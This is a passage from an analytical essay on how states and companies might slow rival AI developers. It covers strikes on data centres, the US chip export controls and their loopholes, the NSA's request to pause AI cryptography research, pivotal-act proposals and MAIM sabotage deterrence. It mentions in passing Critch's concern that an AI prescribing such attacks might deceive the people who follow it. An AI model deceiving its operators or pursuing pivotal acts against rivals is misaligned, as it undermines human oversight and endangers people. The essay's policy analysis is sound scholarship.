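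This risk is greatest when the target wasn't trying very hard before the attack, which by Braut-Hegghammer's account was true of Iraq. A state that has left AI to its companies has much more room to speed up than a company that is already spending all the money it can raise, and an attack might persuade the state to take over the work, pay for it and hide it.

Two other political scientists, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, published a statistical study in 2010 of when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, other states' nuclear weapons programmes between 1941 and 2000. An attack was more likely if the two states had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies were very different.

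The study explains why states attack nuclear programmes but doesn't measure how much delay the attacks cause. That delay is harder to measure because states attack the programmes that frighten them most, which may differ in many ways from the ones they leave alone. The finding also points to a gap in the oracle proposal, because a government ready to bomb a hostile country's data centre would need another method for data centres run by an ally or by its own companies.

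### Data centres as targets

The war of 2026 also provided the first evidence of what happens when armies attack the data centres that AI runs on. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the London defence research institute RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. Amazon confirmed the damage within days, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

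*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes immediate failures in banking and payments. Cloud companies normally protect their customers by keeping copies at several nearby sites. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this protection failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain region was still offline in mid-September, and that Amazon said it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Investors noticed the strikes too, and OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease for a huge planned complex in Abu Dhabi, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times.

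The customers recovered much sooner than the buildings. Amazon told them to move to other regions, and by September most had done so by restoring backups or copying data that had survived. The company was spending $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. The strikes had kept three buildings closed for more than six months, but they did very little to reduce Amazon's total computing power.

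Iran may not have expected more than that. RUSI's researchers suggest it wanted to harm America's allies, cause disruption and send a message. They think it very unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used the buildings, since cloud companies don't publish client lists or say where each client's work runs.

NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* says that American or Israeli forces also reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran in March. On 6 April another strike damaged the data centre at Sharif University of Technology, one of Iran's best universities. The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) quotes one response, that Iran's knowledge "is not embedded in concrete". State media said that the data centre supported the country's AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as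 US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). If so, the strike is the closest anyone is known to have come to bombing a national AI programme, though nobody has shown that this was its purpose.

### How AI development differs from uranium enrichment

That reply is truer of AI than of nuclear weapons. Nobody can copy enriched uranium, so a country that loses its stock has to make it again. An AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can be copied like any other file. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and the programs that trained the model take up far less. A developer with copies of both in another country would still have them after a bomb destroyed the building that held the originals.

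The researchers also survive, unless the attackers kill them. They can keep improving their methods on whatever computers are left, and better methods reduce the number of chips they need.

Chips are a better target, because people can't copy them either. The largest data centres are also easier to find than a centrifuge plant in a tunnel. The planned complex in Abu Dhabi would need five gigawatts of electricity, more than two Hoover Dams provide, and nobody could hide its power lines and cooling equipment. Ordinary customers could leave Amazon's damaged sites within months, but a developer in the middle of a large training run would struggle to find tens of thousands of spare chips elsewhere. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with Amazon, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is.

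How much delay an attack causes depends on how many of the chips it destroys. Suppose that a training run needs a time *T* with all of a rival's chips, and that attackers destroy a fraction *f* of them before it begins. If the work slows down in proportion, the delay is

*T* × *f* / (1 − *f*)

For a run of three months, this gives the following figures.

| Share of chips destroyed | Delay to a three-month run |
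|---|---|
| 11% | 11 days |
| 50% | 3 months |
| 90% | 27 months |

The first row uses the share of centrifuges that Iran lost to Stuxnet. The long delay in the last row is somewhat theoretical, because the rival would buy or rent new chips. If it could replace everything in a year, the delay could not be much longer than that. Attackers therefore have to destroy nearly all of a rival's chips at about the same time, and then stop it from getting more.

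Cutting off the supply of AI chips looks easier than finding every data centre. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely in Taiwan, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. No single factory controlled the supply of centrifuges in this way, and Iran learned to build its own. But an attack on chip factories would hurt every buyer, including the attacker's own companies and allies. Developers would also still have the millions of chips they already own, so the attack would come too late to stop a rival who was a few months from finishing.

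The number of targets also matters. In June 2025 the attackers concentrated on three nuclear sites in one country, and a fourth plant may have escaped them. AI developers work in several countries, some of which have nuclear weapons, which Iran did not. Even a perfectly accurate strike on a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war.

### What an oracle could have added

The people who attacked Iran already had most of the technical help they needed, including, in 2026, the Maven system for choosing targets. An oracle would have been most useful for the questions they got wrong or could not answer.

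An oracle that could read every intercepted message and satellite picture might have worked out where Iran was likely to move its uranium, just as a better reader of the Bitterfeld reports might have foreseen the Soviet bomb. But if no record showed which lorry carried the uranium or which tunnel it entered, the oracle could at best have honestly given a list of places with a probability for each. To act on it, the operators might have had to bomb several places that were probably empty.

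Better timing is a more promising example. The bombing began on the day inspectors were due to visit the plant at Isfahan. If the attackers had waited a few days, they might have learned where the plant was and what it contained, but they might also have lost the advantage of surprise or given Iran time to move the uranium. An oracle could have compared these risks better than tired officials who were already carrying out a plan. But Iran had declared the plant only the day before, so the oracle would have had to work very quickly, and somebody with authority would have had to stop the operation at the last minute.

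An oracle could also have predicted Iran's response, perhaps warning that Iran would shut out the inspectors or that a war would put American data centres in the Gulf at risk. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* describes a later claim by Iran that it had attacked Amazon's site in Bahrain again because of alleged American strikes on a nuclear plant under construction. Predicting retaliation is particularly important to operators whose oracle runs in a data centre, because that data centre is an obvious target if they attack a rival's computers. They could lose the system they were relying on for advice about what to do next.

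An oracle's advice could not have supplied everything the attackers lacked. They needed Iran to admit inspectors and give up its uranium, but Iran refused, and it could just as freely have refused an offer drafted by an oracle. Advice also could not replace the missiles that the United States had used up or win back voters who had turned against the war. The attackers would need missiles and public support again each time the delay to Iran's programme ran out.

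A government can keep up legal and commercial pressure for much longer than a bombing campaign, and at much lower cost. This is mainly how the United States has tried to slow other countries' AI developers.

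## American attempts to slow AI developers

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls on computer chips to hold back AI development in China. No other powerful state has kept up such an effort against rival AI developers for so long. The controls are public, work through ordinary law, and aim to slow Chinese companies down, so they fall far short of a pivotal act. But American officials knew from the start that they wanted to cut off chips, so the controls are a fair test of what a government can do when it doesn't need an oracle to find the target.

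### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls on chips. It sets technical thresholds that determine which chips the rules cover, then names the destinations and buyers for which a seller needs a licence. The seller applies, and BIS approves the sale, sets conditions or refuses. For some destinations, it refuses by default.

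Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but relies on Taiwanese factories to make them, so a law that covered only shipments from American ports would achieve little. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and over later sales from one foreign country to another.

The main threshold is a chip's total processing performance, or TPP:

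TPP = *trillions of operations per second* × *bits in each operation*

Nvidia's A100, for example, performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992.

Officials can't follow every chip, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on sellers to find out who their customers are. It can punish a seller who ignored warning signs and bar a foreign company from buying American technology, but by then the chips have usually arrived.

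### From the first rule to the rule on remote use

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 for computing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but had slower links.

BIS dropped the test of link speed a year later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that, at the same time, BIS extended the licence requirement to all 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and to any company based in one of them, wherever the company took delivery.

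Nvidia then designed a chip for the new limits, the H20, with a score of 2,368. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for it, but reversed its position three months later. In January 2026 the government went further and offered to license chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800, more than three times the score of the chip it had restricted in 2022. The Federal Register (2026) lists the conditions. For instance, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

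The most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, never took effect in practice. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, in its last days. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and restricted exports of some models' weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the main requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, under President Trump, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officers not to enforce them.

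The ordinary controls on chip shipments did not stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries' data centres, because the chips never entered China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule BIS issued on 19 November 2026 to address this. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an arms embargo.

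"Significant" means a combined score of more than 12 million, or about 760 H200s. That many chips can run a model for a fair number of users, but a leading developer trains its models on many times more. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one customer's work over several connected sites. It also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers only after receiving the chips.

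The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for smugglers to divert chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists some exemptions. Companies based in the United States can still ship to their own sites in the five countries if the exporter reports every month, and the limit on remote use does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

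The government can act quickly. The rule took effect three days after BIS filed it, and the public can comment afterwards, until January 2027. But data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so some Chinese developers could keep using rented chips until mid-February.

### How long each gap stayed open

The table below counts from the month each gap opened. It counts smuggling and remote use from October 2022, because the first controls gave people a reason for both.

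| Gap | Opened | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with slower links (A800) | November 2022 | New thresholds, October 2023 | 11 months |
| Sales to Chinese companies' foreign offices | October 2022 | Licence requirement, November 2023 | 13 months |
| Weaker chips (H20) | October 2023 | Licence requirement, April 2025, reversed in July | 18 months |
| Smuggling through South-East Asia | October 2022 | Licences for four countries there, November 2026 | 49 months |
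| Renting chips in overseas data centres | October 2022 | Rule on remote use, November 2026 | 49 months |
| Learning from rivals' model outputs | by January 2025 | Nothing in the rule of November 2026 | over 22 months |

In 49 months, a rival who needed two years to build a dangerous agent could have finished it on rented chips.

Some of these dates make the government look faster than it was, because a rule does not close a gap by itself. BIS had required licences for Chinese companies' foreign offices since November 2023. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS still had to issue guidance in May 2026 confirming that this requirement remained in force after it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. It is even harder to put dates on smuggling. American officials suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips, Stan reports, but the amount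 of smuggling is inherently uncertain.

The last row concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. Chip controls can't prevent this, because the customer receives only text. Companies that sell models can close suspicious accounts, but a developer that wants a billion users can't easily tell which of them are collecting training data. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that by November 2026 the American developers and the government were cracking down on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on.

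### The size of the lead

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how far the best models whose weights anyone can download, several of which are Chinese, are behind the leading American models. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on a common index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

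Other measurements of the gap differ somewhat. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging old and new models by the same benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was written. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. That would probably make the Americans' real lead longer, though Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

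The controls did not stop Chinese developers or even produce a widening lead over them. Among the Chinese models that Raschka lists, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out in early 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Three models are a small sample, but they show no sign that Chinese developers fell further behind over four years of controls.

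Defenders of the controls can answer that the gap would be even smaller without them, and there is some evidence for this. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it lacked the computing power to serve them. This evidence is suggestive at best, because American companies also run short of chips.

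*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) gives a more direct forecast. According to unnamed sources, Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If they are right, Moonshot relied heavily on rented American chips, and the gap that BIS left open for 49 months mattered most. But Moonshot's backers would have a motive to say this, since a company that lobbies against a rule has reason to describe the damage as severe.

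A longer interval matters because a model falls one day further behind for every day its developer takes to replace it. If a new model is *L* days behind on release and the next comes *R* days later, the average lag in between is

*L* + *R* / 2

If Moonshot's models are always 64 days behind on release and releases are six months apart, the lag averages about five months and peaks at eight, just before the next release. If releases are a year apart, it averages about eight months and peaks at 14. The full effect of losing overseas chips would therefore be to add roughly three months to the average lag, or more if each new model also started further behind.

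That is probably too simple, because smaller updates fill some of the interval and other Chinese companies also release models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, followed Kimi K3 by little more than three months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible gap of up to nine months, which is in the same range.

The second reading seems better, since chips are plainly scarce in China and more of them would help. But nobody can observe how large the gap would have been without controls, and it depends on more than chips. Amazon can buy all the American chips it can afford, yet its open model was almost three months further behind than Moonshot's.

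Which of the two readings is right matters less to an oracle's operators than to American trade policy. On either reading, at least one determined rival was still about 13 weeks behind after four years, and 13 weeks is the short end of Yudkowsky's range for the window. The 90-day grace period in the November rule would have used up nearly all of a window that short.

### The request to pause cryptography research

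Export controls don't slow developers in the United States, and may even help them, since one condition for selling chips to China is that American customers still get enough. In late 2026, the government asked American developers to stop one line of research.

In the preceding months, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had told the government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Jim VandeHei, 2026) reports that Google, to a lesser extent, had told officials of similar progress. The companies had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, and the administration asked the companies to pause. One of its fears was that China would steal the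 work.

VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies then paused, but Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who say that all three did. One source said Anthropic had held off since October, and both said Google had nearly stopped the work in November. In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December, the two companies don't announce a pause. They say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

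The statement also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Companies that had paused reluctantly might well make this argument without mentioning the pause. Reuters's sources describe frustration among the researchers, which is consistent with a reluctant pause.

The government probably could not have compelled them. The NSA is an intelligence agency, not a regulator. The Commerce Department can restrict exports of cryptographic technology, and can treat sharing it with a foreign employee in California as an export, but it can't use that power to tell American employees what to study. The president can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, which normally excludes a company's own research. A 1951 law lets the government keep an invention secret, but mainly once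 somebody has applied for a patent. Any order to stop studying mathematics would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption programs and eventually failed.

The NSA is now considering formal rules. Reuters reports that the rules might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at important findings. Reuters could not find out whether they would be binding, how the government would impose them or who would enforce them.

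A request from the NSA may still be hard to refuse. VandeHei writes that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he compares to a secret regulatory regime. A company that needs those officials' goodwill for its next product is not entirely free to refuse, even if it has the legal right to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also seems to have agreed with the principle. He said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies handle such work, because encryption is a special case.

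The request did well in two respects that matter to an oracle's operators, speed and secrecy. The talks began in the summer and Anthropic had apparently paused by October, much faster than any of the larger gaps in the export controls were closed. The request also stayed secret for months. It probably helped that only a few companies had to know and that each already had reasons to keep quiet.

But the companies gave up very little. Breaking codes is a small part of their work, and nobody asked them to stop building more capable models, which their whole business depends on. The pause also applied only to Americans. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research, and that nobody can keep a monopoly on mathematics. One of Reuters's sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months while, on some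 estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If that figure holds for cryptography, Anthropic had lost nearly two-thirds of its lead, though the gap there may well be longer, as it is in cybersecurity generally.

The episode also resembles the oracle proposal in a more ordinary way. Unreleased AI models had helped people make an important discovery, and the remedy was clear, because the weaknesses don't affect the newer encryption standards that governments already recommend. Anthropic and OpenAI still expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to those standards, a schedule they call aggressive. They had been planning to take several years.

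Warning people also conflicted with keeping the secret. When the government publicly urged everyone on 2 December to change their encryption, it told every rival that there was a weakness to find. The companies are withholding their methods, but a researcher who knows that a weakness exists can search for it with much more confidence.

### What foresight could have saved

The rule BIS issued in October 2022 restricted a chip only if it passed two tests, so a seller could avoid the restriction by designing a chip to fail one of them. A good oracle would have pointed this out before publication, which would have prevented most of the 11 months in which Nvidia could sell the A800. The oracle could also have listed the other likely responses, including rented chips, shell companies and distillation, and proposed wording to deal with each.

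It is unclear how much time this would have saved in total, because ignorance can explain at most 12 of the 49 months in which Chinese companies could rent chips abroad. Officials knew about the problem for the other 37 months and didn't solve it. BIS was asking the public how to deal with cloud computing as early as October 2023. The January 2025 rule included instructions for cloud providers, and Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that some had to ask whether a customer meant to export the model it was training.

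American export controls met resistance for several reasons, and better advice would have helped with only some of them. American companies lose sales when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps chips out of China, so they lobby against the controls. Morrison Foerster says that BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, who did not want Washington to decide how many chips they could buy. An oracle could have drafted a rule that did less harm to their interests, but it could not have made Nvidia indifferent to lost sales or obliged Malaysia to put American security ahead of its own data-centre industry.

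The rival can also retaliate. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by a listed one, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* (2025) describes. This closed an obvious loophole that had let blacklisted companies buy through subsidiaries. China responded with sweeping restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, and within six weeks the United States had suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce.

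Disagreements inside the American government may also have caused delays. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule on remote use and directed BIS to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. The announcement gives no explanation, but BIS probably did not think of the rule as its own, since it stressed that others had written it.

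A system that could read shipping records and company registers might help BIS enforce export controls by identifying which of a thousand buyers to visit. The same number of officers could then catch more smugglers. But someone would still have to get into the data centre and count the chips, often in a country whose government has no wish to find violations. The new rule adds to this work because officers must now establish who is using the chips as well as where they are.

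BIS made its main moves a year or more apart, so it would have had time to ask the oracle for fresh advice after each reply by Nvidia or Moonshot, as the helper in the chess experiment did. But American officials would still have had to choose between slowing China and other things they wanted, such as export revenue, rare earths and good relations with allies. In January 2026 they chose to sell China better chips. An oracle's operators who wanted to stop every rival would need governments prepared to make the opposite choice and keep to it when the other side retaliated.

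## Proposals to stop AI development by threat or by agreement

Export controls only slow rival developers. People who want to stop rivals have proposed three main methods, none of which needs an oracle. One laboratory could disable all the others, states could threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, or governments could negotiate a halt.

| Method | Who acts | What has to stay secret | Force needed | Time |
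|---|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory disables the rest | A company | The whole plan, perhaps for years | Enough to stop every other developer | Less than the company's lead |
| Threats of sabotage | Rival states | Spying and methods of attack, but not the threat | Cyberattacks, then missiles | Months after detection, and again whenever the rival rebuilds |
| Negotiated halt | The United States and China, then other states | Very little | Inspections and sanctions, with attacks as a last resort | A year or two to prepare the checks, then a decade or more |

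### One laboratory acting alone

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch criticises the idea that the first laboratory with a safe, powerful AI should use it to shut down every other laboratory by force. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed this. By force he means anything that violates other people's property or the norms of public communication, even if nobody gets hurt. The laboratory might wipe its competitors' data, send tiny robots to destroy their chips, flood the media with campaigns to shut them down, or threaten to do such things.

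Critch argues that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. The laboratory has to recruit people who are comfortable attacking the rest of their industry. Such people find it hard to work with outsiders in good faith, and as the staff grows they start to distrust each other, because any new colleague might turn against the plan. Some leave for other companies and take the secret with them. Competitors who hear of it fear for their property and even their safety, so they hurry and take more risks. If the laboratory gets its powerful AI, the staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can stop them.

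Such a leak shortens the window in the time condition, and a laboratory would struggle to prevent one. It has to keep the secret for as long as the AI takes to build, and the people who know it are probably the researchers its competitors most want to hire. In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the chief executive would also worry about these employees, because developers who are willing to break into other companies for the greater good might take a copy of the AI and use it against their employer.

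An oracle's owners would face most of the same problems. An oracle can't attack anyone by itself, but competitors would still fear what its owners meant to do with its advice. They couldn't tell from outside whether the owners were asking about new medicines or about how to destroy chips. Critch thinks it is dangerous for an AI even to prescribe an attack on this scale, because the AI might be deceiving the people who follow its instructions.

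He says only that these harms might outweigh the benefit. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is otherwise almost certain could accept every harm on his list and still want to go ahead. But that person would also have to explain what happens afterwards. A company that destroyed the world's AI chips would make an enemy of every government, and governments can rebuild chip factories. To make the effect last, the company would have to hold off their armies or persuade the governments to leave the factories closed. An oracle might be able to plan for that, but a company has no soldiers, police or courts to carry out the plan.

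### A process with many participants

Critch agrees that humanity should have some way to shut down a dangerous AI in an emergency, but he objects to AI developers being the ones who prepare it. He instead proposes a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each make part of the change.

Critch gives the example of an "immune system" against rogue AI, made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that can disable computers with electromagnetic pulses. This would be a pivotal act if a single institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if one group designed the devices and various countries chose to install them on their own territory. Critch thinks the process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier because it alarms fewer people.

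Critch also suggests that before a company has a very powerful AI, it will probably discover other surprising abilities in its systems. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and they can help to bring in regulation. Similarly, in 2026 AI companies told the American government about weaknesses in cryptography, and officials asked them to pause that research. This supports Critch's view that evidence can persuade a government to act, but the request covered only a small part of the companies' work.

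In the comments on the second essay, Yudkowsky asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that vague plans easily sound less frightening. Another commenter was equally doubtful about the devices. He thought they would amount to missiles with a different warhead, so a false alarm would mean firing at an innocent data centre, possibly in China or Russia.

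Yudkowsky is right that Critch's example would need coercion as soon as one important country refused to take part. But Critch's main point is about who uses the force, which matters even if the amount of force is the same. A government that closes a data centre under a public law can hire inspectors openly and keep up the pressure for years, which a company attacking its competitors can't do.

One of Critch's readers described a trade-off between technical ability and political power. Unlimited amounts of either would make the other unnecessary, but real plans need some of both. An oracle would probably add more to its owners' technical ability than to their political power, so they might be tempted by plans that need very little agreement from others.

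### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, leaves the use of force to states. It centers on mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's AI project before it is complete, rather than waiting for an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the prospect of sabotage will discourage rivals from attempting such projects.

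Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, set out the reasoning. A country that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that made its rivals' nuclear arsenals useless. Russia, for example, would not be comforted by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Powerful states would therefore rather disrupt such a project than wait to see what its owner did. In outline, they would proceed as follows:

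1. They watch each other's AI projects, at first mainly through spies.
2. They look for a bid for dominance. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs develops the next generation of AI without human help.
3. They warn the rival and make clear what would provoke an attack.
4. If the rival carries on, they move from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres.
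5. If that fails, they may attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The proposal also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the first two steps would work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which owed much of its success to better methods, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. States could also see threats that don't exist, for example if a rival bought many chips just to expand its cloud services. And spies who learn enough to judge a rival's progress may learn enough to copy it, which could provoke a conflict.

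Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms, because most large AI projects are not bids for dominance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two projects out of 100 are. If analysts recognise 95% of the real bids and wrongly accuse 5% of the harmless projects, they will accuse about seven projects, five of them harmless. An oracle that reduced both kinds of error to 1% would lower this to about three accusations, one of them false. This is probably the most useful thing an oracle could do for deterrence, but a third of the attacks would still hit a harmless project in a country that might strike back.

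### Red lines and dispersed computing

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the point at which a rival's project provokes an attack. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, and other states must be able to detect a crossing and explain the line clearly in advance. The attacker must also be credibly able and credibly willing to act. The threatened harm must outweigh the rival's gain, and the rival's leaders must respond to harms and benefits.

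Abecassis thinks MAIM's red lines are its main weakness. AI systems take over research gradually, so there may be no single day when a rival clearly crosses the line. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve models after training. The threat of sabotage is meant to help states demand inspections, but without inspections, states may not know when to carry out the threat.

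Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without precise lines. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no one has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. The power grid comparison is not very close, because a country gains little by blacking out American cities in peacetime but might gain a great deal from crossing a vague line on the way to superintelligence.

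Critics also doubt that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that developers can rebuild data centres, move a training run elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, and that a developer who protects them against attack falls behind rivals. This may be true for now, but it depends on AI continuing to need so much equipment in one place. A defender of the proposal, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that states could agree to keep their computing centralised so that it stays vulnerable.

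Abecassis adds that developers who discover damage to a model can restore an earlier copy. In the war games he describes, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects repeatedly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He admits that the sample is small, but the pattern resembles the record of attacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

### How large a threat would have to be

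A threat only to delay a project may not deter anyone. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) observes, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops the programme voluntarily or somebody sabotages it. The state might therefore take the chance that the sabotage fails.

A formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this more exact. The paper uses it for a state deciding whether to launch a nuclear first strike. Let *I* be the cost of the attempt, *π* the chance that it succeeds and *D* the damage the state suffers if it fails. The attempt is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

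*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

A state that builds superintelligence under threat of sabotage faces a similar choice, where *π* is the chance that sabotage doesn't stop the project. In the following figures, the project costs 1.

| Chance of avoiding sabotage | Prize needed if the state loses only its project (*D* = 0) | Prize needed if it also suffers damage worth ten projects (*D* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
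| 50% | 2 | 12 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,090 |

If a government thinks superintelligence is worth 1,000 times what the project costs, only the last of these six cases would deter it, because the attackers would have to be almost certain to succeed and also threaten a heavy punishment. Leaders may be more cautious than the formula implies, since many would hesitate to risk a vast investment and a war even if the average result looked good. Abecassis thinks this helps the case for MAIM, though he warns that fear of falling behind could make the same leaders reckless.

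The paper concludes that nuclear-style deterrence would fail in a race for very capable AI because the loser could not strike back. That is a good reason not to wait until a rival has finished, but it is less of an objection to MAIM, which relies on disrupting the rival's project before then.

A threat large enough to deter may also start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy of 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case the United States could ignore its threats. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only remaining means of attack, and the situation would become much less stable.

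Hendrycks and Khoja say that most of these dangers come from the race itself, because frightened states would attack each other's projects anyway, and that MAIM would at least give them warnings and gradual steps. This is a reasonable case for talking about red lines, but it doesn't show that the threats would stop a determined rival. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that any state would pursue superintelligence at all costs if it expected such a response, though they argue that MAIM would be useful even if one did. They hope it can hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something more reliable.

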